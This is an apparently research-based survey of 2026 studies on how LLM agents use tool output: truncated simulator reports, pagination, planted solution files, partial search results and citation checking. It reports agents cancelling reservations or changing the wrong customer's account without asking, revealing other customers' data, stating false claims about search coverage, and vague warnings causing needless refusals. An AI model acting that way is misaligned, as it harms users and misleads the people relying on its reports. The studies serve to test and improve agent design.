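The most detailed evidence comes from *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that use PHREEQC, a program that simulates chemical reactions in water. The agent writes an input file describing the water and what to add to it, runs the program, and gets a report of the resulting acidity and many other quantities. The longest reports are almost 850,000 characters.

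Zhang and Qomi (2026) had already published 200 multiple-choice questions for such agents in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*. Zhang and colleagues re-ran all of them and kept the 158 whose correct answer the simulator reproduced exactly. The wrong options usually differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an estimate isn't enough to choose between them. Without the simulator, no model scored above 46.2%.

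Each agent could write, list and read files and run PHREEQC, for up to 24 steps. In the inline condition, the tool returned the report itself, but cut the middle out of any report longer than 100,000 characters. In the other main condition, the tool returned a table of contents with the line number where each section starts, much like the outline of the refund policy, and the agent had to request the lines it wanted.

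With the table of contents, accuracy fell by 11.3 points for GPT-5.1 and 7.9 for GPT-5.2. It changed by less than a point for GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Only GPT-5.1's drop was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing five models. A sixth model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 50.0% to 27.8%, mainly because it ran out of steps before submitting an answer. That happened on 80 questions with the table of contents and 33 with the report inline.

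The table of contents didn't reduce input tokens much, either. GPT-5.2 read about 61,800 per question with it and 65,700 without it, a 6% reduction. The reduction was small partly because the model took more steps when it had the table of contents.

### Following the right value through each run

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the agent ran the wrong simulation, never saw the right value, or saw it and answered something else. PHREEQC always produces the same output from the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could find out from the logs:

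1. They rebuilt every input file as the agent had run it and ran it again, which took 11,007 simulator calls.
2. They searched the new output for the right value, to see whether the agent had computed it.
3. They searched everything the agent had received from its tools, to see whether it had seen the value.
4. They checked whether the agent had answered with it.

This method locates where a run went wrong without needing a person or model to judge. It can make mistakes when a matching number belongs to a different quantity, but it agreed with the researchers' own reading in 52 of 58 runs. The last three columns of the table cover the 137 questions with numerical answers. Sonnet has no inline row because the researchers lacked full logs for its inline runs.

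| Model | Delivery | Left the report unopened | Computed the right value | Saw it, if computed | Answered with it, if seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Inline | 0% | 52.6% | 98.6% | 94.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | Table of contents | 53.0% | 54.5% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Inline | 0% | 65.0% | 96.6% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Table of contents | 60.3% | 62.5% | 90.7% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Inline | 0% | 73.7% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
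| GPT-5.4 | Table of contents | 41.8% | 80.0% | 91.2% | 89.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Table of contents | 10.5% | 86.9% | 98.9% | 98.0% |

Multiplying the last three columns gives the share of questions on which the agent computed the right value, saw it and answered with it. For GPT-5.2, this is 59.8% inline and 46.7% with the table of contents. If only the "computed" column had changed, the share would have been 57.5%, so most of the loss came after the agent had already computed the right value. (Agents also got some questions right without seeing the value, often by picking the nearest option.)

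GPT-5.4 lost answers in the same way, but it computed the right value more often with the table of contents. The two effects roughly cancelled out, so a builder who looked only at final accuracy would have missed the problem.

### Answering from a different file

When Zhang and colleagues read 30 failed runs, only one involved opening the wrong section of the report, though Zhang and Qomi had attributed the loss to agents having trouble navigating it. The GPT models often didn't open the report at all. They answered instead from a second file, where PHREEQC can write quantities of the agent's choice with more digits.

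Question 121 asks for the pH, a measure of acidity, of pure water with a little sulphuric acid added. The options are 2.750, 2.751, 2.748 and 2.745. GPT-5.1 set up a file for the pH and ran the simulation. It received a table of contents that listed the report section with the answer, but it opened the pH file instead, found 2.75065 and answered 2.750. The correct rounding is 2.751, which the simulator had printed in the report. The unopened report was only about 7,000 characters long, or roughly 1,700 tokens.

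When cutting off the extra digits led to a wrong option, GPT-5.2 chose that option in 26 of 35 runs, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Sonnet in one of 35. Sonnet also read its own files in most runs, but it usually opened the report too.

In other runs, the agent had asked for a different quantity, such as a logarithm, so its file didn't contain the right value, and it answered from the quantity it had. This is closer to the refund example, because the agent decided what it needed before seeing any results and then didn't check the full text.

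Skipping the report isn't necessarily a mistake. A chemist might prefer 2.75065 to 2.751. When Zhang and colleagues removed the answer options and asked GPT-5.4 for the number, it didn't open the report on 97 of 145 questions. It got 57% of those right, compared with 65% of the questions where it did open the report, a fairly small difference. Whether skipping the report does harm depends on whether the text the agent reads instead differs from the original in a way that matters. Section 2 of the refund policy does, because it lacks the 60-day rule.

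### Testing the cause

Agents don't run identical simulations each time, so some of the difference between the conditions could be due to chance. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues took GPT-5.2's inline runs on 131 questions and stopped each at the first successful simulation. They then continued each run from that point both with the full report and with the table of contents. The agent could read files and answer but not run another simulation. Over three repeats, it scored 71.2% with the report and 61.8% with the table of contents, a loss of 9.4 points. The loss was 10.1 points on the 115 reports short enough to deliver whole.

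They also tried three remedies. In the first, they told the agent that the report was authoritative and that it should copy the value from the report rather than from the agent's own files. In the second, they gave the agent the rule for rounding and told it not to cut off digits. In the third, they gave no instruction but delivered the whole report whenever it was under 100,000 characters.

| What the agent got | GPT-5.2: report unopened | GPT-5.2: used the value, if seen | GPT-5.2: accuracy | GPT-5.1: report unopened | GPT-5.1: used the value, if seen | GPT-5.1: accuracy |
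|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table of contents only | 57.0% | 83.5% | 63.3% | 48.7% | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| With the rounding rule | 55.1% | 81.5% | 59.5% | 45.9% | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| With the authoritative file named | 0% | 98.8% | 66.8% | 1.6% | 99.2% | 61.7% |
| Whole report if short enough | 5.3% | 94.9% | 67.9% | 1.1% | 98.5% | 61.8% |

Naming the file got the agents to read the report, and when they saw the right value, they gave it as their answer about 99% of the time. The rounding rule didn't get them to read the report or answer correctly, and agents that had just read the rule still picked the cut-off number in 31 of 44 cases. The accuracy gains are less certain than the change in reading, because the first row comes from a single run per model.

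When the instruction named the file, GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% with the table of contents, compared with 70.9% and 76.6% in its two runs with the report inline. On-demand delivery can therefore beat inline delivery when the agent knows which text to open.

Zhang and colleagues tested only commercial models, which they could reach only through the companies' services. The Claude models ran without extended thinking and the GPT models without a reasoning-effort setting, so the effect might shrink or disappear with more reasoning. The researchers tried only one wording of each instruction, and they don't know why Sonnet behaved differently. The tool descriptions may also explain part of the difference in reading, since the inline description discouraged extra file reads while the other told agents to use them. But the loss remained in the 131-question test, where both versions had the same instructions.

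### Later pages, search results and planted answers

The PHREEQC agents had a second file to answer from. Most agents don't, but they can usually see other information that looks like enough to answer from.

Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), in *Agents Don't Paginate*, examined logs from MCP software that connects coding agents, such as Claude Code and Cursor, to services like code hosts and project trackers. The software shortened responses that were too long and let the agent ask for the next part, but no agent ever did. The paper doesn't give the number of shortened responses, but for two types of request, 28% and 37% of the responses exceeded 8,000 tokens. The count also covers only explicit requests for the next part, so it would not include narrower searches that agents ran instead.

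Two other teams shared statistics from their agents' logs. Petrova and colleagues write that the zero rate does not carry over to these collections. They explain in an appendix that they observed it only in their own software and couldn't verify it elsewhere, so the other teams' agents may never have asked for more either. The zero rate is consistent with Fan and colleagues' experiments, where agents rarely used the recall tool.

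If agents read only the first part, one remedy is to put the most relevant items at the top. Petrova and colleagues tested this with five models and 100 coding tasks. For each task, the models received a description of a software problem and a list of files, and had to name the file that needed changing. Sorting the list by keywords put the right file first in about 70% of cases instead of 50%, but the models' accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points in either direction, and none of the changes was significant. They conclude that the right file has to be in the first part, but its position there hardly matters. However, they told the models in the prompt that the right file was on the list and instructed them to ignore the order, which makes the result less surprising.

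Excerpts can also stop an agent from reading further. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) gave agents questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. A search returned short excerpts from five passages, and the agent could open any passage in full. The agent had instructions to open at least one before answering, unless an excerpt contained the exact answer.

Roh and Han found that GPT-5 mini, on its lowest reasoning setting, often answered without opening anything. It did so for 215, 261 and 617 questions in three sets of 1,000 each. It was right in 58.1%, 42.1% and 22.5% of those cases, so the excerpts were often not enough. The set where it did this most often was also the hardest. An excerpt here is much like a preview of the refund policy that happens to include the 30-day rule.

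In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested agents with something more obviously useful, a complete solution to their task. In two sets of programming and command-line tasks, they put the solution in a file in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, where agents handle everyday jobs such as email and calendars, they added a command whose description said that it "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often three models saw the file or command and how often the models used it.

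| Tasks | Saw the solution | Opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks) | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

A clearer file name didn't make agents more likely to open the file. In one set of SWE-bench runs, they opened SOLUTION.sh 8.4% of the time and SOLUTION_TO_THIS_SPECIFIC_TASK_READ_THIS_FIRST.md 7.0% of the time. This casts some doubt on the idea that a better heading would lead the support agent to Annex B. But the coding agents came across the file name while looking for something else, whereas the support agent would read the outline to choose a section.

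An agent might also have good reason not to use a ready-made answer, since doing so could be cheating or the answer could be a trap. For cases where agents saw the solution but didn't use it, Engländer and colleagues had another model read the agents' subsequent reasoning. It found no case in which the agent suspected a trap, and at most 4.9% in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. The agent usually didn't mention the solution at all. Written reasoning may not include everything that influences a model, but these agents seem to have overlooked the solution rather than rejected it.

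### Interface choices that get agents to look

Making the text available is not enough, but general encouragement to explore helps somewhat. On Terminal-Bench, telling the agent to investigate every file it found raised the share of runs in which it used the planted solution from 23.1% to 37.1%. The same instruction raised success on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, from 40.0% to 44.5%.

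Timing seems to matter too. When the solution appeared and the harness immediately prompted the agent to reflect on what it had found, the share rose further, to 53.3%. A real harness couldn't easily do this, because it would have to identify which of the many things an agent sees are important.

Agents with only a command line used the planted solution more often than agents that also had a file editor, perhaps because they had to look around more. But they also solved fewer tasks, so removing the editor isn't worthwhile for most builders.

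Roh and Han had the harness reject any answer given before the agent opened a passage, and return an instruction to open one. On the questions that GPT-5 mini had answered without reading, accuracy rose by 14.9 to 19.9 points. On the full question sets, it rose from 79.6% to 82.8%, from 64.4% to 69.7% and from 34.2% to 43.6%. A stricter prompt also reduced the number of answers given without reading, but didn't raise accuracy as much.

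Adding the top passage to the conversation automatically worked less well than making the agent ask for it. Accuracy on the three sets changed by −0.1, −7.4 and +3.9 points. The passage appeared as though the user had sent it, and some agents responded to it instead of answering the question. One thanked the user for the extra context and asked whether it should re-evaluate. In ordinary inline delivery, the text comes back as the result of the agent's own tool call instead.

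Requiring an agent to read a passage has a weakness, because opening any passage meets the requirement. This did little harm in Roh and Han's experiment. On the two sets where they could check, 94% of forced reads reached a passage that supported the right answer. But the support agent could meet the same requirement by opening section 2 of the refund policy, and it would still refuse the refund.

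The PHREEQC results suggest that an instruction works better when it names the text to read. For the shop, this could be a line above the outline: "Annexes contain exceptions. Check them before refusing a request." The person writing that line has to know that annexes can override the main rules, but doesn't have to foresee a customer's question about a faulty kettle. A summariser given only the document's name has to guess much more. However, no one has tested such a line on a refund policy, and "check the annexes" is less precise than the name of a single file.

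A tool can deliver short documents whole without such knowledge. At four characters per token, the refund policy has about 48,000 characters, well under the 100,000-character limit that Zhang and colleagues used, so the agent would receive Annex B without having to ask for it. The choice between an outline and an instruction would then arise only for longer documents.

Builders can also check their own agents' logs. Zhang and colleagues recommend looking at which file the agent read before it answered. For the shop, the log would show whether an agent opened Annex B or stopped at section 2.

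### Stronger models and more reasoning

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate of the models for which Zhang and colleagues had full logs, and it skipped the report least often. GPT-5.4 skipped it less often than GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but still in four runs out of ten. However, a model that solves more tasks doesn't always look at more of what it finds. In Engländer and colleagues' experiments, GLM-4.7 solved 63.1% of the original SWE-bench tasks, compared with 45.9% for gpt-oss-120b. When a solution was available, GLM-4.7 used it in only 5.9% of runs, compared with 17.4% for gpt-oss-120b, partly because GLM-4.7 came across the solution file less often.

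More reasoning usually helps. When gpt-oss-120b saw the planted solution on Terminal-Bench, it used it in 18% of runs on the low reasoning setting, 37% on medium and 46% on high. In AppWorld, it hardly ever used the solution on any setting. When Roh and Han raised GPT-5 mini's reasoning from minimal to medium, it read too little and then answered wrongly far less often. Its accuracy on the hardest set rose from 34.2% to 67.1%, a much larger gain than the compulsory read brought.

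At medium reasoning, the compulsory read no longer helped. Accuracy was unchanged on one set of 100 questions and fell by 7 and 4 points on the other two. On the set with the 7-point fall, the compulsory read used up steps that the agent needed to finish. A rule that helps a weak agent may therefore hinder a better one.

By contrast, when Roh and Han allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash 1,024 tokens of thinking before each response, the share of questions it answered without opening a passage rose by 5.7, 24.8 and 42.6 percentage points on the three sets. It also got 44, 67 and 73 fewer questions right out of 1,000. Roh and Han don't establish why, but the model may have used the extra thinking to work out an answer from the excerpts and its own memory.

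Newer versions of most of these models have since come out. The newer models in Lencevicius's experiment, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, almost always looked up a missing fact when they could, but they had nothing else to answer from. The PHREEQC agents could use their own files, and Roh and Han's agents could use excerpts. A fair test of the newer models would have to give them similar material that they could easily use instead of looking up the missing fact.

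## How partial search results lead to wrong actions

A shop can pay a wrongly refused refund the next day, but an agent that cancels the wrong person's flight may be unable to get the seat back. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how the form of a search result affects whether agents take irreversible actions like this.

In the main example, a user tells an AI travel agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. Two reservations match that name, and the request doesn't show which one the user means, so the agent should ask.

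### Two reservations for Sophia Silva

Zhao and colleagues wrote 16 such requests across 14 subject areas. For each request, the agent had one tool to search, one to open a record, and one to take the action. The description of the third tool marked the action as permanent. The system prompt gave only the agent's role. Each agent attempted each version of the experiment 80 times, and the researchers counted how often it took the action.

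They tested 36 earlier models from many vendors and, separately, the newest Claude and GPT models they had access to. The table gives the share of runs in which agents acted.

| What the search returned | 36 earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
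| The first of two, from a tool whose description mentions the limit | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The earlier agents were given a count showing that a second reservation existed, yet they still acted in 54% of runs, compared with 20% when they could see both reservations. Most of them could report the count correctly when the researchers asked for it separately. Several models mentioned the count in their written reasoning in at least 85% of the runs in which they then acted.

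As with on-demand delivery, the agent could get the rest with one more call. Most earlier agents made that call in fewer than half their runs. They acted in 8% of the runs in which they had opened the second reservation and in 74% of the others. The agents chose whether to look, so some of this difference may reflect how cautious each model is. But the difference still averaged 48 percentage points when the researchers compared runs of the same model on the same request.

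The newest models opened the second reservation in every run with a count, and never acted. More reasoning had a similar effect on gpt-oss-120b, an older model. When its reasoning effort rose from low to high, the share of runs in which it opened the second reservation rose from 8% to 95%, and the share in which it acted fell from 95% to 3%.

When the search showed only the first match and gave no sign of another, the newest models acted in 93% to 100% of runs. It is hard to call this the models' mistake, because the tool had the same description as the one that lists every match. A single result therefore looked like the only match.

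A vague warning can also stop models unnecessarily. The note that other reservations may match stopped the newest models in most runs, but about as often when only one reservation existed. When given the number of matches, they always acted if there was one and never if there were two.

The percentages depend on the set-up. Each request was a single message, and no user was available to answer questions, so the experiment measured how often agents acted without asking, not how often they chose the wrong reservation. The records were invented, and the search showed one match at a time, while most real tools show more. Zhao and colleagues therefore rely on comparisons between versions, but they tested the newest models on only some of them.

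### Why a better model can't make up for the missing sign

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to any agent. Suppose one database contains a single reservation for Sophia Silva and another contains two, but everything the agent can read is the same in both. The agent's behaviour can depend only on what it reads, so until it asks the user a question, it is equally likely to act in both cases. If it cancels without asking in 79% of runs when there is one reservation, it will also do so in 79% of runs when there are two.

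The general version covers tools that sometimes reveal the difference. Let *α*₁ be the probability that the agent acts before asking anything when one record matches, and *α*₂ the same probability when two match. Then

|*α*₁ − *α*₂| ≤ *TV*.

*TV*, the total variation distance, measures how well the agent can tell the two cases apart from what it reads. It is the largest difference between the two cases in the probability of any set of things the agent might read. If a tool revealed the second match in only one search out of ten, an agent that searched once could be at most 10 percentage points less likely to act when there were two matches than when there was one.

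The same limit applies to safeguards such as an extra instruction, a second model that reviews the action, or an approval rule, because they can use only the same text. If that text is identical in both cases, the safeguard reduces how often the agent acts by the same amount in both.

The researchers tested an instruction telling agents to stop and ask if more than one record fit or if a record contradicted the user. When the search gave a count, the instruction cut the rate at which the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%. When the search showed only the first match, the instruction made most agents much less willing to act, but no agent's rate differed by more than 9 percentage points between requests with one match and requests with two. The instruction also led to unnecessary questions, with 16 of the 36 agents acting on a quarter or less of the requests for which the search listed a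 single match.

The same reasoning applies to the truncated refund policy. Suppose two shops have policies that begin with the same 4,000 tokens, but only one has an annex on defective goods. If the tool returns only those 4,000 tokens, with no notice that the text is cut off and no way to read the rest, an agent will refuse refunds for faulty kettles equally often at both shops.

### When an agent may act

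Requests take some things for granted. "Cancel the reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits. Linguists call such an assumption a presupposition, and Zhao and colleagues use the idea to define when an agent may act. They call an action licensed if every claim it rests on meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled.** What the agent has read shows that the claim is true. For example, a search that lists every match returns one reservation.
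- **Resolved.** The agent has asked about the claim, and the user has settled it, for instance by naming the reservation, or has told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- **Disclosed.** The agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

This standard is strict because it applies however unlikely a second match is. An agent whose search shows only the first match would have to ask every customer, even if shared names were very rare. With a count of the matches or a complete list, the agent can skip most of those questions.

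Agents could instead tell the user about the other match, but they seldom did. The researchers gave 13 earlier agents a version of the task in which the action could be undone, and some acted more often as a result. Of the 12 that acted after seeing a count, 11 told the user about the other match in no more than half of those runs. A user who doesn't know that anything went wrong has no reason to undo the cancellation.

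In the refund example, the refusal depends on the claim that no other rule covers faulty goods. The customer can't confirm this because she hasn't read the annexes. The agent has to read the rest of the policy or tell her that it has seen only part.

### When the user says a folder is empty

A count worked much better when it contradicted something the user had said about the record the agent was about to change. In a second set of 16 tasks, users made requests such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty." The search result then gave either the folder's item count, which was one, or the item itself.

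The table compares the folder tasks with the reservation tasks. Each average includes only agents that usually acted when there was no obstacle, which leaves 18 for the reservation tasks and 27 for the folder tasks.

| Request | Acted when there was no conflict | Acted after a count | Acted after a listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel the reservation | 97% | 65% | 24% |
| Cancel the reservation; "There is only one" | 98% | 78% | 33% |
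| Delete the folder | 83% | 67% | 69% |
| Delete the folder; "It is empty" | 95% | 28% | 29% |

Deleting a folder that contains a file isn't necessarily wrong if the user never said the folder was empty. When the user did say it was empty, agents opened the contents about three times as often and usually stopped before deleting it. Seeing a count rather than a listing made almost no difference. The newest models never acted on a false claim that a record was empty.

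By contrast, agents acted more often when users falsely said there was only one reservation, even though the count showed two. GLM-4.7 changed the most. With the false claim, the share of runs in which it acted rose from 9% to 95%, and the share in which it opened the second record fell from 79% to 5%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents check claims about the record they are about to change but trust claims about other records unless they can see those records. Other differences between the tasks could also explain the result. In the folder task, a file proves the user wrong, while in the reservation task, either reservation might be the one the user meant. Listing both reservations also gives the agent a second identifier to choose from. Until someone tests these explanations separately, a tool used by weaker models should show the competing records as well as how many there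 are.

### Two customers with the same name and zip code

Zhao and colleagues then tested longer conversations with tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers. In its online shop, one tool finds a customer by name and zip code and returns only the first match. No two customers in the original data share both, so the benchmark never tests what happens when the tool leaves out a match.

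The researchers added a second customer with the same name and zip code to 87 tasks. Thirteen earlier agents worked through all of them, giving 1,131 conversations per version. When the tool returned the added customer first, agents changed that person's records or used their payment method in 23% of conversations. This rose to 26% when the simulated user could also give their street address if asked. In most of these cases, the agent hadn't questioned whether it had the right account.

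Newer models did little better. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote to the wrong account in 18 of 80 conversations. They had always opened the second reservation when a tool gave a count, but this tool didn't give one.

The researchers compared four versions of the lookup tool. The table covers conversations in which the user knows their street. The averages give equal weight to two groups of conversations: those where the added customer comes first in the data and those where the added customer comes second.

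| Lookup | Wrong-account changes | Revealed the other customer's data | Named the other customer's street | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second customer | None possible | None possible | None possible | 66.0% |
| First match, added customer first | 25.8% | 92.0% | 28.1% | 11.8% |
| First match, average | 12.9% | 46.0% | 14.2% | 38.4% |
| Every match, average | 4.2% | 30.1% | 11.1% | 54.9% |
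| Every match with the street partly hidden, average | 0.9% | 7.6% | 63.7% | 64.5% |
| Street check | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

Returning every match prevented many wrong changes, but agents then often read both matching customers' profiles to tell them apart, and revealed the other customer's data in 30% of conversations. This suggests that passing on everything isn't always safest. Hiding the house number helped limit these disclosures, but agents then asked users to choose between two streets, which revealed the other customer's street.

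The street check avoids both problems:

1. The agent searches by name and zip code.
2. If two customers match, the tool replies that two users match and that it needs a street address. It doesn't return either account.
3. The agent asks the user for their street and searches again.
4. The tool returns the account whose street matches. If there isn't exactly one, it returns an error and still reveals no accounts.

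The zeros in the table are expected, because the design makes wrong-account changes impossible when a user knows their street and gives it truthfully. The useful finding is that agents completed about as many tasks as when there was no second customer. The check doesn't prove a user's identity, because anyone who knows the street can pass it. The experiment didn't include users who lie about their street or don't know it. It also didn't compare the check with giving the agent the full list and an instruction to ask for the street, which might work as well.

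The agent has to ask a question whose answer can tell the accounts apart. In the test where users hadn't been told their street, the two newest models changed the wrong account 14 times after raising a doubt about it. Ten of those changes came after an answer that couldn't have identified the right account, and none came after an answer that did identify it.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, put the check later, between the agent's decision and the action. Their agents had to identify the right person, document or event before they could act. This eliminated actions on the wrong target, which occurred in 24% to 26% of runs without the check, but task completion fell from about 74% to 26% to 32%. Part of that fall comes from the scoring, which counted a question to the user as an uncompleted task. The agents without the check weren't allowed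 to ask questions. In tau-bench, by contrast, the simulated user could answer and the conversation continued.

### Marking what a tool leaves out

Many tools don't indicate when their results are incomplete. Zhao and colleagues had a model read the source code of 418 lookup tools. Of the tools from MCP servers and general toolkits that limit their results, 85 (40%) didn't indicate that more records existed. For 73 of those 85, the underlying service did indicate this, but the tool dropped the information. For example, a tool for the payment company Stripe leaves out the service's "has_more" field.

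The researchers chose the servers by hand, so the 40% may not apply to other servers. Nearly all of the 85 tools return at least ten records, which would be enough to show both reservations for Sophia Silva. Only four of the 418 clearly returned just the first of several matches. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of 15 tools from the ToolUniverse collection, also found that incomplete information was the most common problem.

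MCP has no standard way to mark a tool's result as partial. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026), the July 2026 version lets a server indicate that more results exist when it lists its tools, prompts or resources, but not when a tool returns data. A result can carry the label "complete", but according to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), this means only that the call has finished, and data may still be missing. The protocol also lets a tool reply that it needs more input from the user, which a developer could use for a street check.

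Tool authors can put the missing information in the text instead. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant for a historical archive. For 1920, its search tool returned "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Jeffries gave three models the same results, once with the original wording and once with the true total included. False claims about the total fell from 62% of answers to none.

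Clearer wording helped with other gaps too. One tool's output described a search of the "FULL text" of documents, when the tool had read only the first million characters. All the answers based on that wording made false claims about what the search covered, compared with 8% when the output included the limit. But labels did little to prevent errors with identifiers. Even when the output labelled a number as belonging to a document, 94% of answers wrongly presented an identifier from the output as the number of a scanned page. Jeffries concludes that software has to check identifiers, much as the street check does with addresses.

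These results come from one system and concern answers, not actions. The models also couldn't make further tool calls. Besides facts, the new wording included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so some of the improvement may have come from the instructions.

Telling agents what to do next when results are cut seems to help. *TurnCost* (2026) examines coding agents whose tool outputs had been cut. When the notice suggested ways to narrow the search, 76.9% of the agents' next actions did so, compared with 44.0% when the notice made no suggestions. Only 50 notices made no suggestions, and they may have appeared in different situations from the others. Still, narrowing a search may suit agents better than paging through results, since the agents in Petrova and colleagues' logs never asked for a second part.

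For the refund policy, a tool that cuts the text after 4,000 tokens could end its output with this notice: "Lines 1-200 of 600. Not shown: the rest of section 4, sections 5-6, Annexes A-C. Request more by line number." Ordinary software can write this because the position of the cut is recorded. It can't list what's missing from a model's summary, because nothing records which rules the model left out. The tool could still add the original's length and headings to the summary.

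## Whether a person can check the answer

When the shop's agent refuses a refund, the customer may want to see the rule behind the refusal. An engineer investigating her complaint needs to know where the mistake arose. The form of the tool's output affects whether the text the agent read still exists and how easily either of them can find the relevant passage.

### What a check needs

To check an answer, a person needs a claim specific enough to be true or false, a pointer to a place in a source, and the text that the agent read.

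Suppose the agent received only the summary that left out Annex B. It writes, "You can't return the kettle, because the shop accepts returns for 30 days," and links to the refund policy. The link is real, but the customer can't tell from the screen that the agent never read the policy. If the shop kept the summary, the engineer can compare it with the policy and find the omission. Without it, the engineer can't tell whether the summary left out the annex or the agent overlooked it in the full text.

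*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article about health misinformation, separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's situation and what she plans to do. Section 2 of the refund policy exists and supports the 30-day claim, but it isn't adequate for a customer whose kettle is faulty.

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper on research agents, argues that a log of the agent's actions is not enough to check its claims. It says every key claim should link to specific evidence, contradictions between sources should stay visible, and checking should take little effort. By that standard, the shop's refusal would have to link to both section 2 and Annex B.

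### Four kinds of pointer

The simplest pointer is a link to a whole page, but models sometimes invent the address. According to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while GPT-4 with a search engine didn't invent any. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that newer systems still fabricate 3% to 13% of addresses. Software can catch invented addresses by comparing each link with a list of the pages the agent fetched. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues do this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) when they test research agents.

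Even with a genuine link, the reader has to find the relevant passage. The customer can confirm the 30-day rule from one line, but to confirm that the policy has no rule about receipts, she has to read all 30 pages, which would probably take more than half an hour.

The model can also write out a quotation, which the reader can search for and software can check against the source. Without that check, the model may drop an important word such as "defective". Quotations work badly with a summarising tool, because the agent can only quote the text it received. A search of the refund policy would not find the summary's wording of the 30-day rule, even though the rule is real. A search of the summary would find it, but that only shows that the agent copied its tool's output correctly.

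Software can avoid copying errors by storing the source and cutting the quotation out of it by position. Anthropic's web fetch tool makes this possible:

1. The tool retrieves a page and gives Claude its text, along with the time of retrieval.
2. Claude writes an answer. If the developer has turned citations on, each cited claim comes with the document's number and title, the start and end positions of a passage, and the passage itself.
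3. The developer's software can cut the characters between those positions out of the stored page and show them next to the claim.

The documentation doesn't explain how the tool produces the passage in step 2, so a careful developer would carry out step 3 and compare the two. Even an exact passage would omit any text the tool had already cut off or filtered out. The tool may also return a stored copy older than the live page.

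An exact passage can also mislead by leaving out context. Hirsch and colleagues tested passages that two research systems had copied from web pages, and found that 3.8% of one system's passages and 6.4% of the other's lacked context that a reader would need.

### Replaying the agent's search

The fourth kind of pointer is a record of the agent's searches, with line numbers, so that another person can repeat them. In *Beyond Top-K*, Tamang, Vyas and Hazarika (2026) built READ, a set of MCP tools, for this purpose. The agent can list files, get an outline of headings, search for words, and read up to 400 numbered lines at a time. None of the tools uses a model, so the same call on the same file always returns the same text.

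For the refund policy, the record might show that the agent requested the outline and lines 31 to 60, but never lines 541 to 570, where Annex B is. A link or quotation wouldn't show this, because it only points to text the agent cited.

Line numbers no longer point to the right text if the document changes. Tamang and colleagues published the line ranges that each system read, along with a program that checks whether the line numbers of the expected answers are still correct in another person's copy.

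READ was tested on a 780-page financial report from the Indian state of Gujarat, which shows why a short quotation may not be enough to check an answer. Some of the report's tables are in lakh (hundreds of thousands of rupees) and others in crore (tens of millions), and the unit is typically 13 lines above the figure. A person who saw only the cited line could be wrong by a factor of 100. With READ, both the agent and the person checking its answer can request the lines above the figure.

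Replaying a search also repeats any error in the stored text. When software converted the report from PDF, it put the decimal point of an interest rate in a different table cell, so 11.00 became 1100, and anyone who replayed the search would read 1100 too. Such errors affected only 11 rows, but finding them required the original PDF.

Tamang and colleagues asked 51 questions about the report, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with each system. They called an answer grounded if every figure in it appeared in text the system had retrieved.

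| System | Correct answers | Grounded answers |
|---|---|---|
| READ | 58.8% | 58.0% |
| One keyword search | 51.0% | 67.3% |
| Keyword and vector search combined | 29.4% | 72.0% |
| Agent with a vector search tool | 27.5% | 42.6% |
| One vector search | 15.7% | 47.9% |

READ's lead over keyword search was not statistically significant, and tuning raised the single vector search to 35.3%. READ's answers were also less often grounded than those of two simpler systems. Tamang and colleagues suggest that an agent which reads more text has more chances to state a figure that isn't in it. The definition of "grounded" may also explain some of the gap. Taken literally, it counts a correctly calculated difference as ungrounded, and READ answered 44.4% of the arithmetic questions correctly, while the combined search answered none correctly. A replayable record makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't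 prevent them.

The table compares the four kinds of pointer.

| Pointer | Errors it can exclude | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a whole page | Invented addresses, if software compares them with the pages fetched | Claims that the page doesn't support, and omissions |
| Quotation written by the model | Invented or altered wording, if software searches the source for it | Missing context, claims that go beyond the quotation, and omissions |
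| Passage cut out by position | Invented or altered wording | The same as for a checked quotation |
| Replayable search | Invented line ranges, and uncertainty about which parts the agent opened | Misreadings, and errors in the stored text |

### Citation precision and recall

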